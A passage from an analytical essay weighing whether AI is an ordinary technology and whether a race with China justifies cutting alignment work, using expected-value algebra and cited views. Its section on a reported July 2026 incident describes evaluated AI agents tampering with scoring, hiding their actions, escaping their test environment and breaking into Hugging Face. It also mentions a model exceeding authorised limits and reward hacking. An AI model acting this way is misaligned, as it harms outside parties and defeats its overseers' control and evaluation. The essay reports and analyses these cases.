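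Krishnan's argument covers the faults that customers notice. A customer will complain if a coding assistant writes programs that don't run, but may be pleased for months with one whose programs merely pass the tests. Epic's sepsis tool had a fault of this kind and passed the company's own checks. A developer gains less by fixing faults that are hard to see, and can lose time to a competitor who doesn't fix them.

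Companies in ordinary industries have often competed by cutting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor list American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation as examples. Customers and workers couldn't easily judge how safe a product or workplace was, and the cost of accidents fell on others rather than the companies. Regulation ended these races by making the companies bear that cost. People fixed many of the faults in past technologies after accidents and under legal pressure, so the history of technology doesn't show that faults always get fixed in time.

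Social media shows how long the delay between harm and correction can be. Investigators can usually tell when failed brakes caused a car crash, but researchers still disagree about whether recommendation algorithms cause the harms they seem to cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Correcting harms after the fact will work badly for the uses that resemble social media unless somebody gathers evidence early.

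If AI is an ordinary technology, some alignment work becomes less urgent. It would be reasonable to spend less on preparing for a system that becomes superintelligent overnight, and to learn more from how models behave in use. Developers would still need to test whether a model does what they intend, look for faults its users can't see, and pay people to fix them.

### Has AI been ordinary so far?

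Adoption figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026. That gain of about four percentage points in eight months is far from the sudden upheaval some AI executives predict. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk given to historians in November, argued that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

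Slow adoption is good evidence about jobs and productivity, but much weaker evidence about loss of control. The Census figure counts firms that use AI at all, so it would be much the same whether their models were reliable or cheated constantly. A dangerous model could also cause harm even if very few firms used it.

The speed of AI research matters more for alignment, because correcting problems afterwards would fail in a fast takeoff. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its development speed. It also estimated that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although it used its own models to make the ratings. These figures suggest that AI is doing a fast-growing share of the work but has not yet made the whole process twice as fast.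 That fits the gradual picture as of autumn 2026, but the share is changing too quickly to assume that progress will stay gradual.

*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from August 2026 that claims AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, based on early evidence from two case studies. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe two such cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which they gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, and an agent that does only the engineering could still save a laboratory a lot of time.

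Narayanan's position has become more guarded. The 2025 *guide to understanding AI as normal technology* claimed that its framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, in laws, institutions and the time experiments take. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by AI improving itself. He still thinks that no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. But the exception covers the case that most worries people who expect a fast takeoff, so somebody has to keep watching for it.

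### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious evidence against the ordinary view comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI was internally evaluating its AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human help. It gave them cybersecurity tasks and expected each to work alone in a closed test environment. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* summarises the August review of the episode by METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research.

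Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to do as OpenAI had intended, and the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation. They shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some tried to interfere with how OpenAI scored them, and others looked for ways to hide what they were doing. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tools, while looking for information to help them finish the tasks or get around the evaluation. According to METR's report, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked.

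On this account the agents were pursuing a good result on a test, much as the program in CoastRunners pursued points, and weren't motivated by money, power or hostility to Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the same boat race in their essay, where they predicted that agents trained to maximise a single, badly chosen objective would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. The July agents were effective enough to break into another company. The comparison isn't exact, since the behaviour may have had causes other than a badly chosen training objective, but the prediction looks much harder to defend than it did in 2025.

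The break-in also counts against a central claim in the *guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it and not when they develop it. OpenAI's agents were still in an internal test when they harmed an outside company. Perhaps an agent with a route to the internet already counts as deployed, but then deployment starts inside the laboratory, well before slow adoption by hospitals and firms can offer any protection.

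The ordinary-technology argument also relies on people catching small failures before large ones happen. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major hack*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers the work of Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. He found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site by 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence stressed that nothing showed the May activity had led to a breach. But it was a small failure that came before a large one, and OpenAI has admitted that, with hindsight, "some early signals" should have prompted it to respond sooner. It also acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them publicly.

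The robot that stole paperclips was supposed to be shut down immediately. But nobody shut the agents down in May, and two months later they did something worse.

One can accept all of this and still call AI ordinary, as Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues in effect do in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026). They object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" because investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may overlook the test's design and the managers' decisions, and so end up making OpenAI's defence for it. The warning matters in practice because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were all looking into the incident by November.

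Nguyen and colleagues are right that OpenAI was responsible for its test. Carelessness in running it explains how the agents got out, but they then went to Hugging Face because they were pursuing something OpenAI didn't intend. Better restrictions on access might have prevented the break-in without any progress in alignment, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice but not their claim that control isn't particularly hard. OpenAI is one of the richest AI companies in the world and was specifically testing its agents' cybersecurity abilities, yet it failed to contain them or to recognise the early signs. If it failed only through carelessness, then control is easy in principle but companies can't be relied on to exercise it, which is another reason to want models that don't try to get out.

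The incident is very weak evidence against slow diffusion, and it doesn't show that a fast takeoff is near. OpenAI and outside reviewers were able to investigate afterwards, and the tangible damage was small. But the incident does weaken the reassuring part of the argument, that harm comes only after deployment and people notice small failures before large ones.

OpenAI's handling of its next model was closer to what the ordinary view predicts. In September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what OpenAI had authorised it to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI found the fault before customers did and held the product back, as a drug company should when a trial goes badly. The fault was similar to the one in July, so OpenAI evidently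 hadn't solved the problem in two months. Testing whether a model stays within its instructions is alignment work, and without it OpenAI could well have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

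## Can AI be just another technology and also a race that must be won?

AI can be both, but not if the race has a permanent winner. Countries often compete over ordinary technologies, and falling behind can hurt them. But they can usually catch up, so the leader has some time for alignment work. If the first country to build advanced AI would dominate the others permanently, AI isn't an ordinary technology, and the reassuring history of electricity and cars doesn't apply to it.

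### Electricity, stealth bombers and nuclear weapons

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander asks who won the electricity race. Perhaps Thomas Edison did, since he got rich, but the balance of power didn't change and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, and Mannheim and Detroit still make them, but Toyota and Tesla now matter just as much. Computers made Bill Gates and Steve Jobs rich, but chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan. Alexander allows one possible exception, a brief period in the Second World War when British code-breaking machines cracked Germany's Enigma cipher.

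Alexander also thinks AI resembles the stealth bomber, rather than nuclear weapons, in all but the most extreme scenarios. When America invented the bomber, which is hard to detect by radar, its enemies had planes that were slightly worse and slightly less stealthy. When America invented nuclear weapons, its enemies had only ordinary bombs, because nuclear weapons have no slightly worse version. He expects that a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI rather than none, and that AI would be all or nothing only in a fast takeoff.

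With the steps filled in, his dilemma runs like this:

1. Either the first country to build advanced AI gets a decisive advantage, or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, rivals can copy or steal the technology and catch up, so a country can afford to delay for alignment.
3. If it does, AI must be improving so fast that nobody can debug one version before a far stronger one replaces it.
4. A misaligned system would then be a catastrophe, so alignment is urgent.
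5. Therefore the race is not a good reason to put alignment off.

Step 2 shows only that the race is not a reason to put off alignment research. Someone can still think the research is a waste of money, because a delay that does little harm may still not be worthwhile. Step 3 assumes that only a fast takeoff could produce a decisive advantage, which Alexander asserts without much argument.

A reader also disputed his history in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, arguing that electricity, cars and computers were all races with winners. In the reader's account, Britain won electricity, and countries such as Austria and Germany took decades to catch up. America led in cars from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included two world wars. By the second, the Americans had more trucks than horses, unlike the Germans. The Soviet Union gave up developing its own computers in the 1970s and stole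 western designs. The reader added that nuclear weapons weren't all or nothing either, because countries kept developing new bombs and ways of delivering them throughout the Cold War.

Someone asked in reply how to distinguish a country that was merely first from one that used its victory to gain an advantage over the losers. Other readers suggested that Germany was short of trucks because it had less oil and less industry, not because it had lost a technological race. That seems the better explanation, since German engineers knew how to build trucks. But the objection weakens Alexander's case somewhat, because a technology can be ordinary in the long run and still help decide a war before everyone has caught up. Alexander partly concedes this when he says that AI might "tip the balance of a badly timed war".

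Stealth aircraft are also a weaker example than he suggests. Arbel and Tokson say that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits on chips, have lasted for decades. They attribute these leads to factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. Knowledge about AI spreads much faster, through published papers, public access to models and researchers who change employers. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, so that they could train their own models on the answers.

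A short delay mostly puts at risk the part of a lead that would spread to competitors anyway. Leads in chips and power stations, which AI also depends on, may last longer, but a country doesn't lose its chip factories when one of its companies spends six weeks on alignment.

### Arguing in the alternative

Alexander's complaint about people who use both arguments sounds like a charge of contradiction. There needn't be one. A lawyer may argue that her client never borrowed the kettle and that, even if he did, he returned it undamaged. She isn't claiming that he returned a kettle he never had. She is claiming that he owes nothing on either story. In the same way, somebody can say that alignment doesn't matter, and that even if it did, the country couldn't afford it:

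- If AI is ordinary, alignment matters little, so it can wait.
- If AI isn't ordinary, whoever builds it first will dominate, so alignment must wait.

This is a valid form of argument. If the two cases cover every possibility, and alignment work should wait in both, then it should wait.

But in the case where AI isn't ordinary, the speaker has to suppose that it is powerful enough for one state to dominate all the others, and therefore powerful enough for a misaligned system to do enormous harm. They can no longer treat misalignment as a small matter, because their reason for doing so was that AI is ordinary, and they have set that aside for the sake of argument. Similarly, once the lawyer argues on the supposition that her client had the kettle, she can't explain a hole in it by saying he never touched it.

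The argument might still succeed if a rival's victory would be so bad, or misalignment is so unlikely, that a country should accept the risk and hurry. But anyone who argues this has to compare the danger of a rival winning with the danger of misalignment, as Hegseth did, at least in form, when he wrote about "imperfect alignment". Mentioning only China leaves out the second danger.

The two cases also leave out a third, in which AI is dangerous but gives nobody a lasting lead. Alignment would then matter and rivals would catch up quickly, so neither reason for putting alignment off would apply. Anyone who relies on the two-case argument would have to rule this possibility out, but it looks rather like the present. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in the same month a Chinese model beat leading American ones at front-end coding.

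### Does a race need a finish line?

Anyone who holds both claims at once, rather than one as a fallback for the other, has to explain how an ordinary technology could be a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the word doesn't fit, because a race has a clearly defined goal. Every government wants its economy to grow, they argue, but "there is no GDP race". A decisive strategic advantage would be a clear goal, and they can't see what else could be. Without such an advantage, losing is also much less frightening, because the leader couldn't dominate the other countries and they might eventually catch up.

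Arbel and Tokson reach a similar conclusion from the history of weapons, which have always spread to other countries able to build them. They say a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, by destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and monitoring it forever, or by credibly threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who talk about winning should tell the public if this is what they mean, but suspect that most haven't thought that far ahead.

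They object to treating an American lead as something the country must win no matter what, though they don't deny that it is worth having. They think it would bring the same sort of benefits as a lead in any other competitive industry. America wants its drug companies to do well, but it still weighs the benefits of regulating medicines against the drawbacks. On this view, a government could count lost time as one drawback of alignment work, but it would have to weigh that against the benefits.

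In *AI Race*, a guest article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch agree that AI has no finish line but draw the opposite lesson. They distinguish two kinds of race. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a clear end and a permanent result, and a runner's position before the end doesn't matter. In an indefinite race, which has no end, each competitor's position matters throughout and anyone who falls behind can recover. They illustrate this with the joke about two hikers who meet a bear, in which one puts on his running shoes because he only has to outrun his friend, not the bear.

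Their historical example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Between 1898 and 1912, Germany passed five laws to expand its fleet. In 1906 Britain unveiled HMS *Dreadnought*, which was larger and faster than other battleships and had far more guns, and both countries began building similar ships. Whenever one gained an edge, the other could undo it by building more. But Germany couldn't relax, because it feared that Britain could attack whenever the German fleet was weaker.

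Prasad and Welch fear something similar over Taiwan. If China's AI caught up with America's, and Chinese leaders didn't expect this to last, they might decide to attack while they could. The historian Nick Mulder calls this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia". His example is Japan's leaders in late 1941, who attacked the United States partly because they expected their dependence on it to grow. Prasad and Welch also argue that, in the long run, AI could widen the gap between two economies exponentially, and that the larger economy tends to win a long war. An ordinary industry can matter in such a war, as America's car industry did when it helped to produce tanks and planes.

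This reconciles the two views better than anything Andreessen or Sacks offered. It doesn't require a fast takeoff or a permanent winner, so AI can stay fairly ordinary, and it explains why a country might still mind being a year behind. It also rules out some delays. Prasad and Welch were answering an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If America is six months ahead and China doesn't stop, a long American pause would give up the lead.

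The need to win a race doesn't rule out a six-week delay by a country that is six months ahead. The danger comes from losing the lead, and the country would still be more than four months ahead. Even if it misjudged and lost the lead for a while, it could recover, because an indefinite race has no finish line.

The argument about Taiwan has another difficulty. Prasad and Welch's evidence from the Second World War concerns industrial strength, which takes decades to build, and a slightly better model doesn't give China more shipyards within months. A brief lead in AI would make an invasion much more likely to succeed only if AI could be turned into military power that quickly, and a technology that could would be close to decisive. Claiming that a brief lead is very dangerous therefore weakens the claim that AI is just another technology.

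Xi might believe that a brief lead was enough, even if it wasn't. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same systems and both expect to win a war. This makes it more reasonable to fear a mistaken attack, but it also makes a narrow technical lead a poor deterrent, because a rival that can't measure the lead may not be deterred by it. Cutting six weeks of alignment work to make the lead a little longer might do nothing to deter Beijing.

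The comparison with battleships may also be misleading because competition over AI may not be an arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports the defence analyst Paul Scharre's argument that it fails the standard test for one, because AI has many uses and isn't a weapon that anyone can count, and military spending on it is growing far more slowly than in a real arms race. He thinks it is closer to an ordinary security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. The paper adds that even real arms races don't reliably lead to war.

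Alignment still matters, and Prasad and Welch don't deny it. They want America to increase its lead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming". That is a high threshold, but the usual race argument has no such exception. They also think the race has no end, which means that a country that put off alignment work until the race was over would never do it.

An editor's note in the article adds that it is unclear what the competitors should be trying to build. Before the First World War, navies underinvested in submarines, and in the Second, many were shocked by how much more aircraft carriers mattered than battleships. A country could make a similar mistake with AI if it built the most capable models and then found that its armed forces couldn't rely on them.

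### Competing to adopt AI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers another way to combine the claims. He thinks AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that such technologies help determine which countries become powerful. But he argues that the countries that gain most are those that spread the technology throughout their economies, and they needn't be the ones that invent it. According to a *New Yorker* review quoted by Princeton University Press, which published his *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the industries credited with making America the world's leading economy.

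Others have applied the idea to policy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) criticizes national-security circles for expecting a sprint to AGI within a few years, and argues that America should be training for a "diffusion marathon" instead. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes four contests: a simple race to reach a benchmark first, an arms race, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race, in which companies and countries compete to have developers and customers build on their systems. Only the simple race has a clear finish line, but the lead in it changes monthly and gives nobody a lasting advantage. Sacks is describing a platform race when he hopes that the world will run on American technology.

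Ding's position is fully consistent with the claim that AI is an ordinary technology, but it changes what it means to win. On this view, governments should worry about slow adoption, too few trained workers, and firms that buy AI without reorganising to use it. Delaying the next model by six weeks matters very little, because a general-purpose technology takes several decades to adopt and six weeks is a little over one per cent of a single decade.

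Delay is riskier in a platform race, because a customer who needs a model this month may sign a contract with a rival. The loss is serious only if the customer then stays with that rival. Arbel and Tokson doubt that many will, since AI products have few of the features that tie users to one supplier, and users increasingly switch according to cost and convenience. They admit that there are strong arguments on both sides. If customers do stay, a company that delays loses more, but it is still losing only sales.

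Adoption also gives a country a reason to do alignment work. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that power comes from deploying AI throughout the economy and earning public trust, which makes safety part of competing well. But people can trust a model whose faults they haven't noticed, so competition for trust rewards the alignment work that buyers can see and may not reward the rest.

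There is also little reason to panic about who is ahead now. The Stimson Center thinks China may already be years ahead in deployment. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds this unclear because surveys comparing adoption in the two countries contradict each other.

A stronger objection to Ding is that electricity couldn't do research. If AI speeds up its own development, being at the frontier could start to matter more than it did for steel or cars. A paper by Ding and Allan Dafoe, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss, gives some reason to doubt a sudden change in military power. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which someone still has to manufacture. Slow progress in robotics would limit how fast that could happen. But anyone who thinks self-improving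 AI will overcome such limits can no longer rely on the comparison with electricity, and has moved to the case where AI is decisive.

### Not knowing which kind of AI is coming

Someone could avoid choosing between these pictures by being unsure, and opinions vary enough to make that reasonable. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that many people now expect this much sooner. They also cite sceptics who think that brilliant ideas will still take time to get through procurement and production. Someone weighing these views might conclude that AI will probably be an ordinary technology but has perhaps a one-in-five chance of being decisive.

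Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI will not be an ordinary technology. That person cannot consistently neglect alignment because AI is probably ordinary and also hurry because it might not be. The worst fears about the race and about alignment both depend on that same possibility.

A little algebra makes this plainer. Let *p* be the chance that AI will be decisive. If it is, suppose that putting alignment off prevents an amount of harm *W*, by making a rival's victory less likely, and causes an amount of harm *M*, by making a misaligned system more likely. If AI turns out to be ordinary, the same choice prevents a smaller harm *w*, such as lost sales, and causes a smaller harm *m*, such as unreliable products. Putting alignment off is then worthwhile only if

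*pW* + (1 − *p*)*w* > *pM* + (1 − *p*)*m*.

As long as *p* isn't tiny and the ordinary harms are small by comparison, the answer depends on whether *W* is greater than *M*, and hardly at all on *p*. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to be decisive should discount the danger from a rival and the danger from misalignment by the same proportion, so this belief can't be a reason to fear one and ignore the other. If *p* is tiny, the survival of the free world isn't a relevant concern, and the question is whether lost sales are worse than unreliable products.

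*W* could still be greater than *M* for someone who thinks that China's victory would be dreadful and that even very powerful AI will almost certainly do as it is told. But the second belief is about how easy powerful AI is to control, and being unsure whether AI is just another technology doesn't support it.

### Decisive but easy to control

The remaining position is that AI will give its owner power over everyone else and will also be easy to control. These two claims are consistent. Andreessen comes close to holding both when he describes AI as code that people own and control, and warns of Chinese dominance. If both were true, there would be a strong case for hurrying and little need for alignment work.

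A system that could give one country command over the rest within months would not be just another technology, and the history of technology doesn't show that it would be easy to control. Electricity was controllable partly because it spread slowly and people could fix its faults as they appeared. Such a system would not leave time for that. Anyone who expects it to be easy to control needs other evidence.

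*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why such evidence is hard to find. It argues that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive *military* advantage only under two conditions. First, superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a weaker state could still threaten to destroy a few of the leader's cities. Second, military capability would have to improve very rapidly, because otherwise other states could keep up with projects of their own, or see what was coming and sabotage the leader.

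These conditions make a loss of control both worse and more likely. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces is an immediate threat to its own makers if they can't control it. The winning system would also have to outmatch other countries' best AI as well as their armies, which suggests that AI was improving extremely fast, perhaps because it was doing the research itself. Methods that controlled the old system might not work on one many times more capable, and researchers would have very little time to find new ones. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. They argue only that it is much more likely if AI is decisive than if it isn't, which is enough to make it hard to maintain that AI would be both decisive and easy to control.

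They also provide the support missing from step 3 of Alexander's dilemma. They admit that a country might gain a decisive advantage gradually, but think it more likely to come from a fast takeoff. If a country pulled ahead gradually, its rivals would foresee the result and could steal the technology or attack, and the benefits of its progress would probably spread across borders.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage may require a lead of many levels, although people tend to imagine a single level of AI that gives its owner command over everyone below it. If each level is only a modest improvement on the last, a country might have to be at level 30 when its rivals were at level 15. A self-improving system might open a gap of that size, but such rapid improvement would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control. A country that lost control of its AI wouldn't have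 a decisive advantage, though the AI might.

The best reply, I think, would appeal to a narrower kind of AI.

A program that only found enemy submarines might be decisive without having goals of its own. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate, either by locating and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence used them.

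Even if Fearon is wrong and the submarine-finder works, a government would have to be sure it had found every submarine, because one that it missed could destroy several cities. The government would also need to know that the program was detecting submarines and hadn't just learned to score well in exercises, as the robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping. And building this program would be a military project, so a race to build it wouldn't explain why OpenAI or Anthropic should spend less time aligning a general model, unless such models were doing the military research.

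A different reply from Alexander is that the race wouldn't matter much even if a superintelligence stayed aligned. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. He also argues that such an owner would have enough wealth to let everyone live as they liked, and would do so unless he was a sadist. He admits that the condition about sadists is "doing a lot of work". This is the weakest part of his essay, because rulers persecute people for reasons other than fear, and everyone would depend on the goodwill of a ruler nobody could remove. The rest of the dilemma doesn't depend on this argument.

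Alexander also remarks that everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs is a "doomer", but this is mainly evidence about the people he knows. Evidence about how hard AI is to control is more useful, and after OpenAI's trouble with its agents and with GPT-6.1 Astra, it isn't encouraging. More powerful systems may turn out to be easy to control, but finding that out safely would take alignment work.

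The table sets out which combinations are consistent, which delays each would rule out, and whether alignment could then be neglected.

| View of AI | View of the race | Consistent? | Delay a country couldn't afford | Can it neglect alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Someone wins for good | No | None, because rivals catch up | The race gives no reason to |
| Ordinary | Indefinite, as Prasad and Welch describe | Yes | One long enough to lose the lead | No |
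| Ordinary | A contest to adopt AI, as Ding describes | Yes | Years of slow adoption | No, since users need reliable systems |
| Dangerous, but rivals catch up | No lasting winner | Yes | One long enough to lose the lead, if being behind is costly | No |
| Perhaps ordinary, perhaps decisive | Perhaps decisive | Yes | Depends on the decisive case | No, unless control is easy |
| Decisive and hard to control | Someone could win for good | Yes | One long enough to lose the lead | No, alignment is urgent |
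| Decisive and easy to control | Someone could win for good | Yes, but AI is no longer ordinary | One long enough to lose the lead | Yes, if somebody can show that control is easy |

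## If winning would be decisive, does it pay to cut alignment work?

Cutting alignment work can be a bad bet even for a country that would dominate all the others by building advanced AI first. It makes the country more likely to finish first, but also more likely to lose control of the AI. Nobody knows the probabilities, so a calculation can't settle whether the risk is worth taking, but it can show which disagreements matter and how much someone has to fear a rival before taking the risk makes sense.

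### When a delay pays

Suppose a country has one rival, and whoever builds the decisive system first ends the contest for good. The best outcome for the country is to arrive first and stay in control, so count that as costing nothing. Then let

- *q* be the chance that the country arrives first,
- *m* be the chance that it loses control if it does,
- *n* be the chance that the rival loses control if the rival arrives first,
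- *C* be the cost of a loss of control, whoever causes it,
- *R* be the cost of a victory in which the rival stays in control.

If the country hurries, its expected cost is

*qmC* + (1 − *q*)[*nC* + (1 − *n*)*R*].

The first term covers the cases where the country wins and loses control. The second covers the cases where the rival wins, with or without control. Now suppose the country stops for alignment work, which lowers *m* by an amount *u* but also lowers *q* by an amount *d*. Its expected cost becomes

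(*q* − *d*)(*m* − *u*)*C* + (1 − *q* + *d*)[*nC* + (1 − *n*)*R*].

Subtracting the second line from the first gives what the country saves by delaying. Most of the terms cancel, and the delay pays when

(*q* − *d*)*uC* > *d*[(*n* − *m*)*C* + (1 − *n*)*R*].

The left side is the benefit of a safer system, which counts only if the country still wins the race. The right side is the loss from the added risk that the rival wins. With probability *d*, the rival wins a race that the country would otherwise have won. The rival's chance of losing control then replaces the country's own, and if the rival stays in control, the country suffers *R*.

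The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose the country has an 80 per cent chance of arriving first, and the delay would reduce it to 75 per cent. Either side would have a 20 per cent chance of losing control, and the delay would reduce the country's own chance to 15 per cent. With *C* set at 1, the left side is 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375, and the right side is 0.05 × 0.8 × *R* = 0.04*R*. If a rival's victory would be half as bad as a loss of control (*R* = 0.5), the right side is 0.02 and the delay is worthwhile. If it would be just as bad (*R* = 1), the right side is 0.04 and the delay is narrowly not worthwhile. The break-even value of *R* is about 0.94.

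Even where the delay isn't worthwhile, the margin is small. If the same delay reduced the chance of losing control by 5.5 percentage points instead of 5, it would be worthwhile for someone who thought rule by the rival was exactly as bad as a runaway AI. So the answer depends a lot on how much safety the country gains for each percentage point it gives up in its chance of winning.

The country's position in the race matters too. If its chance of arriving first were only 30 per cent, the left side would fall to 0.0125, and the same delay would be worthwhile only if *R* were below about 0.31. A country that is well behind gains less by making its system safer, because that system probably won't be the first.

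Racers sometimes argue that their side should win because it would be more careful. The inequality can account for this. If the rival had a 40 per cent chance of losing control instead of 20, the expected loss from the delay would rise from 0.02 to 0.025 when *R* is 0.5, so the delay would still be worthwhile. But a country that cuts alignment work to win becomes less careful, which weakens its reason for wanting to win. And if *R* equals *C*, the rival's carefulness makes no difference, because the country regards the rival's victory as equally bad whether or not the rival keeps control.

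### How bad would a rival's victory be?

Alexander puts *R* close to zero. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, he says he would be content for the National People's Congress, the US constitution or Meta's corporate charter to settle the political questions that remain after a superintelligence has made everyone rich. He doesn't think switching from one to another is "a big enough deal" to risk human survival for. He thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all be decent enough not to ruin such a future, and that the people who would ruin it are nowhere near the cutting edge of AI. If *R* were 0.1, the loss from the delay in the example would be 0.004, and the delay would still be worthwhile if it added only about a ninth as much safety.

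Aschenbrenner's fear supports the opposite conclusion. He wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't", as Katzke and Futerman quote him. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the most common version of the fear, in which an authoritarian state uses its advantage to rule the world, abolish free elections and make totalitarian control permanent. Past tyrannies ended because somebody defeated or overthrew them, or because the tyrant died and his successors loosened control. A government with a decisive AI advantage might never have to worry about defeat or revolt.

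Alexander later gave *R* more weight. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), he says that the more important AI will be, the more important it is that the free world gets it first. He still rejects the race argument, but his reason is that safety work has too little effect on the race to matter. In the notation above, he now relies on a small *d* instead of a small *R*.

Fear of lasting authoritarian rule is reasonable, and a government would be careless to ignore it, but setting *R* equal to *C* is a very strong claim. Most people would probably survive even a permanent dictatorship, and a later ruler might choose to allow more freedom, whereas a loss of control could kill everyone. Not every loss of control would be that bad, which lowers *C*, and someone who thinks a sufficiently cruel regime is worse than extinction could put *R* above *C*. For most people, though, *R* is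 probably below *C*, so a delay that trades speed for safety point for point is usually worthwhile for a country in the lead.

*R* may be lower for someone in Brazil or Kenya, for whom it depends on how much worse China would treat them than America would. *R* also measures only how much worse a rival's victory would be than the country's own, which may itself be harmful. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to dominate other states would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, and that American democracy would probably not survive this. They say racing increases the danger because a government that must move quickly and in secret can't consult the public. If they are right, the gap between an American victory and a Chinese one is smaller than a comparison of the two countries today suggests.

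### A race that both sides can lose

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, thinks it hardly matters who wins. In *The Hopium Wars* he distinguishes an arms race, whose winner is better off than the loser, from what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one wins. He argues that AI is a suicide race because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He adds that if America races, China will too, and both will cut corners. He notes that people who favour racing mostly accept that smarter machines could take over, and differ from him only in expecting to stay in control.

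Tegmark is in effect claiming that *m* and *n* are close to 1. If both were 0.9 in the example, and *R* were equal to *C*, the expected harm from the delay would fall from 0.04 to 0.005, because a victorious rival would have only a 10 per cent chance of keeping control. With *R* equal to *C* and the other numbers unchanged, the delay's benefit outweighs its harm once each side's chance of losing control is above 25 per cent. Someone who fears Chinese rule as much as extinction could therefore accept the delay with a less pessimistic estimate than Tegmark's, such as a one in three chance that each side would lose control.

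But extreme pessimism about control is a reason to hold off building AGI rather than to spend a few weeks on alignment work. If control is so hard that no feasible delay would improve it, *u* is close to zero and the delay achieves nothing. Tegmark accordingly wants countries not to build AGI until its makers can give quantitative safety guarantees, like those regulators require for jet engines. Meanwhile, countries would go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals.

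A reader of *The Hopium Wars* replied that the disagreement depends on whether loss of control is a greater danger than lasting authoritarianism. He guessed that Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, and of lasting authoritarianism at more like 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acts to prevent it. This is only a guess about someone else's beliefs, but many people may think this way. A high chance of authoritarian rule weakens the case for delay, because it means the country's own system is less likely to come first. But to justify hurrying, the country also has to know how much hurrying would reduce that chance. Saving six weeks might do little to prevent even a very likely danger.

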